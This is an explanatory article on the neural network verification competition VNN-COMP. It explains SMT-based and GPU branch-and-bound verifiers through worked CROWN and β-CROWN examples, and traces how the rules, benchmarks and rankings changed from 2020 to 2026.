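# VNN-COMP and the rise of GPU branch-and-bound in neural network verification: what the competition's rules, benchmarks and results show

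## What the competition asks tools to do, and the two kinds of method

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in some region. Testing cannot do this, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A failed proof attempt may still turn up an input on which the network goes wrong. Engineers want proofs for networks that steer aircraft or manage power grids, and researchers use them to find out how small a change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it.

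Since 2020 the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared the tools that attempt these proofs. The organisers call one verification question an instance, which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances that they score as one unit. The latest edition had 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks, on networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

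Tools that split each verification problem into many smaller ones and process them in large batches on a graphics processor (GPU) have won every ranked edition. Did they win because their method is better, or because the competition's hardware rules, time limits, scoring and choice of benchmarks favoured it?

### The question and its negation

Write N for the network, φ for a condition on its input and ψ for a condition on its output. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, define the task as proving that

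for every x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ,

or else producing a counterexample. The files that the tools receive contain the negation of this statement:

there is an x such that x satisfies φ and N(x) violates ψ.

The answers refer to the negated property. "Sat", short for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists, so the property is false. "Unsat" means that no counterexample exists, so the tool has verified the property.

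Many of the image benchmarks consist of local robustness queries. A classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score. Each query is built from an image that the network puts in class t and a small number ε. The input condition covers every image whose pixel values are all within ε of the original's, and the output condition requires t to keep the highest score. One benchmark in the 2026 edition uses two small vision transformers and images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, ε is 1/255 (one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale), and a tool has 100 seconds. A counterexample is an image that looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the network.

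A different sort of query comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defined ten properties that these networks should have, and the competition still uses them. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the lowest score determines the advisory. The third property concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. Its input condition requires a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, an intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians from one's own (π would be exactly opposite), and speeds of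 at least 980 feet per second for one's own aircraft and 960 for the intruder. At those speeds the two aircraft close the gap in under a second. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A counterexample would be five inputs that meet the input condition but lead the network to advise the aircraft to carry on as before. Katz and colleagues proved that none exists for any of the 42 networks on which they tested the property.

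To refute a property, a tool needs only one input that violates it (a counterexample), but to prove the property and report "unsat", it must account for every point in the allowed region. Tools can often find a counterexample with a PGD (projected gradient descent) attack, which starts somewhere in the region and follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. If the attack finds nothing, a counterexample may still exist. Researchers call a verifier complete if it would settle every instance of its class given unlimited time, and sound if it never reports "verified" when a counterexample exists.

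### Why ReLU units lead to a search over cases

Most of the competition's networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when its input z is positive, so it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, so it outputs 0. The rest of a simple network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. So once we decide whether each unit is active or inactive, the whole network becomes one linear function, and a linear-programming solver can quickly answer the question about it.

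The difficulty is that there are up to 2ⁿ ways to decide n units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. A general shortcut is unlikely, since Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0, so a single ReLU can compute "a or b or c". With enough such pieces, a question about a network can encode any 3-SAT problem, the standard example of a hard search problem.

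In practice, a tool checks only a tiny fraction of the combinations, because fixing a few units often determines many others. On the head-on property above, Katz and colleagues' program made a total of 52,080 splits across all 42 networks, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22 out of a possible 300. The methods differ in how they avoid the remaining cases.

Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, is a verifier based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). In SMT, a logic engine chooses cases and records which combinations it has excluded, while a separate solver, here for linear arithmetic, checks whether the chosen cases can hold together. Reluplex begins with only the linear constraints, which allow a ReLU unit's output to differ from the ReLU of its input, and then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times, trying first one phase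 and then the other. When it reaches a contradiction, it can undo several splits together. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and finds that the fifth already caused the conflict, it discards the last three together.

Branch-and-bound comes from optimisation. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) recast the yes-or-no question as a search for the worst value the output can take. The tool computes a guaranteed limit on that value. If the limit is good enough, the question is settled; if not, the tool splits the region or a ReLU unit in two and computes a limit for each part. It discards the parts whose limits are good enough and keeps splitting the rest until none remain or it finds a counterexample. How well this works depends on how tight the limits are and how fast the tool can compute them.

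### An example by hand

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(2x), for x between −1 and 1,

and suppose we want to prove that f(x) ≤ 0.25. The two terms cancel, so f is 0 everywhere and the property is true by a wide margin. A verifier that bounds each unit separately does not detect the cancellation.

The crudest form of bound propagation passes intervals through the network layer by layer. The first unit's input lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. The second's input lies in [−2, 2], so its output lies in [0, 2]. Combining the top of the first output interval with the bottom of the second gives an upper bound on f of 1 − ½·0 = 1. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because no x produces both values.

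CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, tracks how each unit depends on x. It encloses every undecided unit between two straight lines. For a unit whose input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN then works backwards from the output, substituting the upper line where a unit has a positive weight and the lower line where the weight is negative, until only a linear function of the input remains.

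In the example the first unit has a positive weight, and its upper line is ½(x + 1). The second has a negative weight, and its lower line is α·2x. Together they give

f(x) ≤ ½(x + 1) − ½·α·2x = ½ + (½ − α)x.

On the interval from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at most ½ + |½ − α|. With α = 0 or α = 1 this equals 1, which is no better than the interval bound. CROWN sets α to 1 whenever u ≥ |l|, as is the case here, so it returns 1.

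The best slope is α = ½, which makes the x term vanish and leaves a bound of ½. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, now usually called α-CROWN, that searches for such slopes automatically. It adjusts all the slopes in the network by gradient steps, much as training adjusts the weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early, the bound may be looser but is still sound.

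The bound of ½ is still more than 0.25. A linear-programming solver would also get ½, even using the upper line and both extreme lower lines at once. So the tool has to split at x = 0, where both units change phase. For x ≥ 0, both are active and f(x) = x − ½·2x = 0. For x < 0, both are inactive and f(x) = 0 − 0 = 0. The bound is exactly 0 on each half, so the tool can report "unsat".

Reluplex would negate the property and search for an x with f(x) > 0.25. It might start with x = 0, a first output of 0.3 and a second output of 0. These values make f equal 0.3, but the first output is wrong because ReLU(0) is 0. Changing x to 0.3 fixes the first unit but breaks the second, whose output should now be 0.6. Correcting that output lowers f to 0, which is too small, so the program has to adjust the values again. After a few rounds, it splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, then x ≥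 0, so 2x ≥ 0 and the second unit is also active, which makes f equal 0. If it is inactive, then x ≤ 0, so both outputs are 0 and f is again 0. Both cases contradict f(x) > 0.25.

Plain bound propagation does not make those inferences from one unit to the other. Suppose a tool with CROWN's fixed slopes splits on the first unit alone. The limit is 0 in the active half. In the inactive half the bound is −x, and the limit is 1 because the calculation uses only −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and not the new condition x < 0. The tool then splits the second unit as well. In one of the resulting cases the first unit is inactive and the second active, which requires x < 0 and 2x ≥ 0. No such x exists, yet the computed limit is still 1, and there is nothing left to split. Optimised slopes solve this example, since α = 0 settles the inactive half immediately. But Xu and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound with these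 bounds alone is incomplete, and their program passes the cases it cannot resolve to a linear-programming solver, which can detect an impossible combination.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the split conditions into the bound itself. In the impossible case, 2x must be at least 0, so adding a positive multiple of 2x never lowers the bound where that condition holds. The bound −x becomes −x + β·2x, which is 0 when β = ½. The program finds β by gradient steps, as it does α. The tool that won the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN, is named after these two multipliers.

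### Why a GPU can bound many cases at once

For a network of realistic size, the backward calculation in CROWN is a chain of matrix multiplications that alternates the network's weight matrices with diagonal matrices holding the slopes of the lines. Subproblems in the same search share all the weights. Their diagonal entries differ because different units are active, inactive or undecided, and their input regions may differ too. A GPU can therefore process hundreds of subproblems, such as the two halves of the example, in one batch, as it does with images during training.

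The simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs, is poorly suited to processing many subproblems in parallel on a GPU. It repeatedly exchanges variables, with each exchange depending on the result of the last, and different subproblems soon need different sequences of exchanges. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers relied on linear-programming solvers to compute bounds and split one subproblem at a time.

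Xu and colleagues' program keeps a pool of unsettled subproblems. In each round it takes a batch, splits each subproblem at one ReLU unit, bounds all the pieces in one pass, discards the settled ones and returns the rest to the pool. They used a batch size of 400 for the smallest of their three test networks and 200 for the other two. When the pool reached 12,000 subproblems, the program fell back on linear programming.

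Splitting at ReLU units suits images, because their input regions have thousands of dimensions and dividing them is impractical. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a tool may do better to divide the input region itself, as the example did at x = 0. PyRAT, a French verifier that entered in 2026, branches on inputs for small problems and on units for larger ReLU networks. Batching works the same way in both cases.

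### How far the two kinds of method differ

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Bunel and colleagues present Reluplex as a special case of branch-and-bound, with ReLU splitting as the branching rule and the relaxed linear problem supplying the bound. Tools of each kind also use techniques from the other. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still does case analysis with an arithmetic procedure at each step, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that by default it also runs a CROWN-style bound calculation whenever the search reaches a new state. α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a conventional solver for mixed integer programs, which are linear programs with some yes-or-no variables.

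The remaining difference is that an SMT-based verifier does a lot of reasoning about each case and may learn from it, while GPU branch-and-bound does little work per case but gets through a great many. If the two units in the example were part of a large network, a solver with clause learning could record that the first is never inactive while the second is active, and skip that combination in every later branch.

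NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, falls on both sides of this line. It uses the clause learning and overall architecture of an SMT solver, but in 2026 its team ran it on a GPU machine. Its good results may therefore come from the logical search, the hardware, or both, so they are not simply evidence for one side.

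## Rules, entrants and rankings from 2020 to 2026

A tool's place in VNN-COMP depends on its method, the machine its team chose and that year's rules. All three changed between 2020 and 2026, sometimes in the same year, so the dates matter in explaining a ranking.

The yearly routine has changed less. In spring the organisers agree the rules with the participants, while tool teams and outsiders such as Collins Aerospace propose benchmarks. The proposer of a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. A benchmark's limits should total no more than six hours, which allows, for example, six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes. Two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this, at 15.0 and 11.5 hours. Teams submit their tools by mid-July, and the organisers run all of them and present the results later that month.

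Teams may tune their tools to individual benchmarks, but they must fix the settings before the organisers release the final instances. The NeuralSAT team runs its tool without tuning. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, used the same approach on every benchmark in 2023, but its team has tailored the approach to each benchmark since 2024.

### The rules year by year

The 2020 edition had no winner. Each team ran its own tool on its own computers, so a shorter running time could come from a better program or a faster processor.

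Most of the current framework dates from 2021. The organisers adopted common file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, and ran the tools on rented cloud machines. They also began ranking the tools, deducting 100 points for each wrong answer and giving fast tools a bonus. If two tools gave opposite answers on an instance, the organisers accepted the majority answer, which works badly when several tools make the same mistake.

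In 2022 the organisers replaced the vote with a rule that a tool answering "sat" must supply its counterexample. They run the network on that input to see whether it violates the property. If it does, every tool that answered "unsat" is wrong. If it does not, the "sat" answer is wrong. The rule treats the two answers differently because a counterexample is easy to check, while an "unsat" answer comes with no evidence. The organisers have since named proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal. The 2022 edition also introduced a standard format for counterexamples and a fully automatic evaluation, for which teams had to provide complete installation scripts.

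*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes two changes made to the scoring a year later. The organisers raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 150 points and removed the speed bonus. Since then a tool has earned 10 points for any right answer within the time limit and nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". The organisers still measure each tool's startup time, but use it only to adjust the tool's time limits.

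These changes are easy to misdate because the organisers reuse paragraphs from one report to the next. The remark that the penalty has increased "compared to 2022" appears in every report up to 2026, although the penalty is 150 in all of them. The reports for 2024, 2025 and 2026 all list a broader range of rented machines among the year's improvements, but the machines have been the same since 2023.

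That list has three machines. One has 64 virtual processor cores, 256 GB of memory and no GPU. Another has 32 cores, 128 GB and an Nvidia A10G GPU. The third has eight cores, 61 GB and an older V100 GPU. No tool in the rankings since 2023 has used the third machine, so in practice teams have chosen between a GPU and twice as many cores.

The next big change was in which benchmarks count. The 2023 competition had ten scored benchmarks and four unscored ones. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition with two tracks, both scored. The participating tool teams vote on every benchmark. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams want it scored, and the extended track if fewer than half do but at least one does. Every benchmark so far has received at least one vote. The rankings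 in the reports are based on the regular track, so the teams decide which benchmarks determine their own rankings.

Their votes have expanded the regular track from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Seven of the eight benchmarks added in 2026 had been in the extended track in 2025, including the small vision transformers described earlier, a traffic-sign classifier, an object detector, a set of power-grid predictions and VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. The eighth was a new set of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. In 2024, when several of these benchmarks were in the extended track, only four tools scored any points there.

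The latest changes deal with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and different processors may add them in a different order, so a network's output can vary slightly between machines. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not another. They published two rankings, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

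Such a tolerance helps the tool that found the counterexample but can penalize the others. If a property requires an output to stay below 1 and the output's true maximum is 0.9999999, a sound verifier will answer "unsat". With the tolerance, however, an input that reaches this maximum counts as a counterexample, and the verifier loses 150 points for a correct proof.

Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed region. If its output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the organisers use a counterexample against tools that answered "unsat" only if the violation is exact.

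The same edition introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. All 24 regular benchmarks were available in both the old and new formats, but four of the six extended-track benchmarks were available only in the new one.

### Entrants and winners

The table covers the six ranked editions. For 2023 and later, it also lists the kind of machine each of the top three tools used.

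| Edition | Entrants and scored benchmarks | Machines offered | Right / wrong answer | Speed bonus | When tools disagree | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 teams | rented, with or without GPU | up to 10 / −100 | yes | majority decides | α,β-CROWN; VeriNet; ERAN and OVAL (tied) |
| 2022 | 11 teams, 12 benchmarks | rented, about equal cost | 10 / −100 | yes | "sat" needs a valid counterexample | α,β-CROWN; MN-BaB; VeriNet |
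| 2023 | 7 teams, 10 benchmarks | two with GPU, one without | 10 / −150 | no | as in 2022 | α,β-CROWN (GPU); Marabou (no GPU); PyRAT (no GPU) |
| 2024 | 8 teams, 12 regular and 8 extended | as in 2023 | 10 / −150 | no | as in 2022 | α,β-CROWN (GPU); PyRAT (no GPU); Marabou (no GPU). After correction: α,β-CROWN (GPU); NeuralSAT (GPU); PyRAT (no GPU) |
| 2025 | 7 teams, 16 regular and 9 extended | as in 2023 | 10 / −150 | no | as in 2022, with two rankings for rounding | α,β-CROWN (GPU); NeuralSAT (GPU); PyRAT (no GPU) |
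| 2026 | 11 teams with 13 tools, 24 regular and 6 extended | as in 2023 | 10 / −150 | no | as in 2022, but only exact violations count against "unsat" | α,β-CROWN (GPU); Vibecheck (GPU); PyRAT (GPU) |

α,β-CROWN has won every time. The places below it have changed a good deal, and until recently many of them went to tools on machines without a GPU.

In 2023, only two of the seven tools ran on a GPU machine: α,β-CROWN, which won, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Marabou and PyRAT came second and third without one. nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University that computes the set of values a network can reach, came fifth, and NNV, which works in a similar way, came sixth. FastBATLLNN came last because it handles only one type of network and so entered a single benchmark.

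PyRAT's developers mention GPU computation for larger networks in their descriptions from 2023 to 2025, but the reports list the tool on the 64-core machine in all three years. If those listings are correct, PyRAT earned these places without its GPU mode.

The 2024 ranking exists in two versions. A tool's total is the sum of its benchmark scores, each a percentage of the best tool's points on that benchmark. With 12 regular benchmarks, the maximum was 1,200. α,β-CROWN reached it, so no tool beat it on any benchmark. PyRAT followed with 1,000.8, Marabou with 751.0, nnenum with 572.5 and NNV with 530.0. These four ran without a GPU. NeuralSAT finished last with 0.

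That zero came from a formatting problem. NeuralSAT and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, wrote their results in a slightly different format from the one in the rules, so the scoring program marked correct counterexamples as wrong. Nobody noticed at submission because the organisers ran the scoring program only afterwards. When Brix and colleagues repaired the files, NeuralSAT rose to 1113.1 points and second place, and CORA rose from 251.7 points to 439.5. Marabou kept its 751.0 points but dropped to fourth. The corrected results better reflect what the tools could do, but the table of participants in the same report still shows the original places.

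On the extended track that year, α,β-CROWN got the maximum of 900 points. The track had eight benchmarks but nine scores, because the power-grid networks appeared in two versions. PyRAT had 398.5 points, and no other tool reached 100, even after the correction. The organisers concluded that the best tools "seem to converge" on bound propagation and branch-and-bound with a GPU. The top two tools in the corrected ranking fit this description, but the next four did not use a GPU.

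In 2025 eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. When counterexamples had to be exact, α,β-CROWN scored 1566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1430.2, PyRAT with 1228.4 and CORA with 987.2. With the small tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 and these four stayed in the same order. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place because the tolerance made 19 of NNV's answers count as wrong. SobolBox, an Indian entry that mainly searches for counterexamples, came last under both rules, but its wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 with the tolerance. It sometimes reports "unsat" because its search found no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound.

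The 2026 edition had by far the most tools since 2023, partly because Stony Brook and Vanderbilt entered two each. Ladner and colleagues report these regular-track scores out of a possible 2,400: α,β-CROWN 2344.0, Vibecheck 2278.6, PyRAT 1813.6, NeuralSAT 1725.5, NNV 1149.5, CORA 1055.5, Bright 1000.5, n2v 984.5, SuperSimple 665.3, ACT 650.3, nnenum 489.3, SobolBox 450.8 and Agate 0. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, and Vibecheck solved 3,108. On the extended track, α,β-CROWN again scored the maximum, this time 600, while Vibecheck scored 574.0 and PyRAT 478.0.

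Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook created Vibecheck, a new entrant, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines several known techniques, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes and a mixed integer solver, with a GPU branch-and-bound search. It finished 65.4 points behind the winner. The runner-up had been 136.7 points behind in 2025 and 86.9 in the corrected 2024 ranking, when the possible totals were much smaller. Vibecheck is therefore the closest rival α,β-CROWN has had in these three years, and it uses the same basic design.

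Several of the other newcomers were unfinished or deliberately simple. Bright, from the University of Kent, is a GPU branch-and-bound verifier still under development. n2v is a Python successor to NNV, and ACT is a testing and verification framework from the University of New South Wales. Agate is an early prototype. A last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid and left it with 955 wrong answers. SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, is a baseline for judging how hard the benchmarks are. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if the bounds are too loose. It solved 1,551 instances without any branching, nearly half of the regular track, and finished ahead of four other tools.

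Teams have moved steadily towards the GPU machine. Two of seven tools used it in 2023, four of eight in 2024, four of seven in 2025 and ten of thirteen in 2026, including all of the top eight. Tools that use this machine do not always run their whole analysis on the GPU. NNV has used it since 2025, but only its statistical method, which gives probabilistic guarantees, runs on the GPU, and the rest of its analysis runs on the CPU.

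The best tool without a GPU in 2026 was SuperSimple, in ninth place. This is weak evidence against CPU-only verification, because the only tools left on the machine without a GPU were a minimal baseline, a counterexample searcher and nnenum. Of these, only nnenum is a complete verifier. It had come fourth in the original 2024 ranking, but in 2026 it entered only about half of the regular benchmarks.

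PyRAT came third without a GPU in 2025 and third again with one in 2026, scoring 77% and then 76% of the possible points. The switch brought no obvious jump in its score, but the benchmarks and PyRAT itself also changed between the two years, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the hardware.

### Marabou's record

Marabou has been the competition's main SMT-based entrant. It came fifth in 2021, seventh in 2022, second in 2023 and third in 2024 (fourth after the correction). It did not take part in 2025 or 2026.

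Marabou rose from seventh to second partly because other teams left. MN-BaB and VeriNet, which came second and third in 2022, did not enter in 2023, and the field shrank from eleven teams to seven. The speed bonus also ended that year, and the benchmarks changed. Marabou may well have improved, but we cannot tell by how much from its ranking alone.

The α,β-CROWN team discovered that the version of Marabou entered in 2023 was unsound on the vision transformer benchmark, one of the ten that were scored. For these networks, Marabou first propagated bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which sometimes reported that no solution existed where the developers expected a counterexample. The scoring was unlikely to catch such errors, because the benchmark's creators had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. Some of the points that put Marabou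 in second place may therefore have come from "unsat" answers it had not proved.

Brix and colleagues repeat the note about this fault in the 2024 report, although Marabou did not enter that benchmark that year. They also list the same code version for Marabou as in 2023, so either the team submitted an unchanged program or the entry was left over from the earlier report.

The 2024 scores give a more detailed picture. Marabou solved every instance and tied for first place on two benchmarks, one with networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts and one with a controller for taxiing aircraft. On two others it came within three points of the top score. It did much worse on the image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes:

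- On CIFAR-100, Marabou found 30 counterexamples and verified nothing. α,β-CROWN found 32 and verified 117 instances.
- On TinyImageNet, both tools found 43 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also verified 131 instances and Marabou again none.

So on these networks Marabou was about as good as the winner at refuting properties, and the whole difference lay in proving them.

Marabou's other large loss came on safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 short queries about sentence classifiers. It got 675 of them right but 402 wrong, and the penalties reduced its score to zero. Without those penalties it would have had 62.5 points on the benchmark and about 813 in total. Its place would have been the same in both versions of the ranking, since PyRAT was well ahead and nnenum well behind.

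Marabou has been absent since then, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Haoze Wu, one of its developers, co-authored the 2025 and 2026 reports, but neither edition has a result for Marabou. The only recent entrant with clause learning is NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

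## The case that GPU branch-and-bound is the better method

The organisers have twice concluded from these rankings that the best tools use GPUs. In their review of the first three editions, Brix and colleagues wrote that successful tools use GPUs and similar hardware "to efficiently handle tight (MI)LP encodings of the verification problem", meaning encodings as linear or mixed integer programs. By their count, every team used only CPUs in 2020, three of the top four used GPU machines in 2021, and all of the top three did in 2022. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues concluded that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch-and-bound.

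The time a branch-and-bound search takes is the number of subproblems multiplied by the time spent on each. Loose bounds are quick to compute but leave more subproblems to split, while a linear-programming solver gives tighter bounds but takes much longer on each subproblem. Supporters of GPU branch-and-bound argue that it largely avoids this trade-off, because it gets bounds as good as the solver's at close to the speed of plain bound propagation. The α,β-CROWN team likewise attributes its tool's strength to bound propagation that is efficient, adjustable and fast on a GPU, together with a search designed for neural networks.

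### How β-CROWN handles splits without a solver

The multiplier β, which removed an impossible case in the earlier worked example, also tightens the bounds of cases that can occur. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that its output f is positive. The search has split a unit whose input is x − y and is now working on the active half, where x − y ≥ 0. Suppose the backward calculation for this half has produced

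f ≥ 2x − y + 1.5.

Plain CROWN minimises the right-hand side over the whole square and gets −1.5, at x = −1 and y = 1. But x − y is −2 there, so the point is outside this half. The tool would have to keep splitting because of a point it had already excluded.

A linear-programming solver would treat x − y ≥ 0 as a constraint and return 0.5, which settles the case. β-CROWN subtracts β(x − y) from the right-hand side, where β is at least 0. Since x − y is never negative in this half, the subtraction can only lower the expression there, and the bound remains valid. The expression becomes

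(2 − β)x + (β − 1)y + 1.5,

and its minimum over the square is 1.5 − |2 − β| − |β − 1|. With β = 0 this is the old −1.5. With β = 0.5 it is −0.5, and with β = 1 it is 0.5, the same as the solver's answer. Between 0 and 1 the bound rises steadily with β, so a few gradient steps are enough to find a good value.

In a deep network the split units may be in any layer, and Wang and colleagues fit their multipliers into CROWN's backward pass. At each layer the program holds one coefficient for every unit's output. It replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line, as before. Then it subtracts β from the coefficient of each unit that the search has fixed as active, and adds β for each unit fixed as inactive. It multiplies the result by the layer's weights, moves back one layer and repeats. For a local robustness query around an image x₀ with radius ε, the final bound is

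c + qᵀβ + (a + Pβ)ᵀx₀ − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁.

Here β is the list of multipliers, a and c are the coefficients and constant that plain CROWN would produce, and P and q give each multiplier's effect on them. The last term adds up the absolute values of the coefficients because in the worst case every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction. In the example, a is (2, −1), P is (−1, 1), q is 0 and c is 1.5.

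With the slopes held fixed, this formula is concave in β, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The program can also stop early, since every non-negative β gives a valid bound. Each round takes about as much computation as a run of CROWN and can still run in batches on a GPU.

Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best α and β and the same limits on every unit's input, β-CROWN returns exactly the solver's bound without using the solver. This is because every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose feasible points all give valid bounds on the first and whose best point gives the exact optimum. The multipliers β are the dual variables of the split constraints.

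β-CROWN can also find tighter bounds than the linear program. The line above a ReLU depends on the lower and upper limits of the unit's input, which a verifier has to fix before it can set up the linear program. β-CROWN computes those limits by bound propagation too, so it can improve them along with the final bound. This adds a great many variables, so Wang and colleagues share them among the units of each layer to limit their number. The larger problem is no longer concave, so β-CROWN may miss the best solution, but any bound it reaches is sound.

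If the split conditions contradict each other, the dual bound can grow without limit, and the program can detect this growth. This makes the search complete for ReLU networks without a linear-programming solver, which Xu and colleagues still needed for this one check.

### The original speed-ups

Xu and colleagues reported that their method ran about 30 times as fast as basic branch-and-bound with a linear-programming solver, and up to three times as fast as the best complete verifiers at the time. Wang and colleagues then tested β-CROWN on three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 robustness properties for each network and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of properties that timed out.

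| Program | How it computes bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear-programming solver | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| Xu and colleagues' program | CROWN with adjustable slopes on a GPU | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| BaDNB | a different dual method on a GPU | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR splitting rule | β-CROWN on a GPU | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
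| β-CROWN, FSB splitting rule | β-CROWN on a GPU | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

BaBSR is the name of both a program and the rule it uses to choose which unit to split. The rule is based on a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. FSB (filtered smart branching) computes bounds for a few of the best candidates before choosing one.

By these averages, the fastest version of β-CROWN was 20 times as fast as BaBSR on Base, 37 times as fast on Wide and 483 times as fast on Deep. The averages understate its advantage on the properties it solved. If each timeout counts as a full hour, three timeouts account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average on Base.

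β-CROWN solved more properties than BaBSR partly because it searched far more branches. On Base, BaBSR explored about 1,020 branches per property, less than one every two seconds. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule explored about 510,000, more than 2,000 a second.

These figures don't show how the programs would compare on machines of equal cost. Wang and colleagues took the other programs' times from those programs' papers and from the 2020 competition, in which each team used its own computers. So the ratio to BaBSR reflects both a better algorithm and different hardware.

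Comparisons among GPU programs are better evidence about the algorithm. On Deep, Xu and colleagues' program needed an average of 2,455 branches and 106 seconds, while β-CROWN, using the same kind of rule to choose splits, needed 205 branches and 6 seconds. β-CROWN includes the split constraints in its bounds, which probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the two programs also differ in other ways. BaDNB, which uses the FSB rule, took about twice as long as β-CROWN did with that rule.

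Another experiment compared computing many fast bounds with computing a few slow ones. SDP-FO uses semidefinite programming, a computationally demanding relaxation that can capture relationships between units that the straight-line bounds miss. On one network for handwritten digits, SDP-FO proved robustness for 43.4% of the test images and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN, stopped early, proved it for 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds. PGD attacks had shown that no sound tool could exceed 76.5%. β-CROWN also led on the other six networks in the comparison, by 1.9 to 13.7 percentage points. Since both methods ran on GPUs, this is good evidence for splitting often with fast bounds.

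Wang and colleagues acknowledged that these tests covered only image classifiers with ReLU units and simple regions around an input, and that the networks were far smaller than those used for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. α,β-CROWN has since gained a branching method for other nonlinear functions, and in 2026 its team entered every benchmark, including the very large VGGNet16.

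### What cutting planes and clipping added

Relaxing each ReLU separately loses information about how units depend on each other. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that restores some of this information. It holds for every real input but rules out some of the impossible combinations that the relaxation allows.

A good cut can remove the need to split, as it does for the earlier one-input network, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(2x). The best bound without splitting or cuts was ½. But the second unit's output is always twice the first's, so a tool can add the cut "second output ≥ 2 × first output", which implies f ≤ 0.

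Finding such inequalities in a large network is harder. Brix and colleagues report that the top two tools of 2022 both added constraints of this kind to branch-and-bound. MN-BaB used constraints that link several neurons, an idea ERAN had brought to the competition a year earlier, and α,β-CROWN took cuts from a mixed integer solver. Its technique, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split, so the GPU can still compute bounds in batches.

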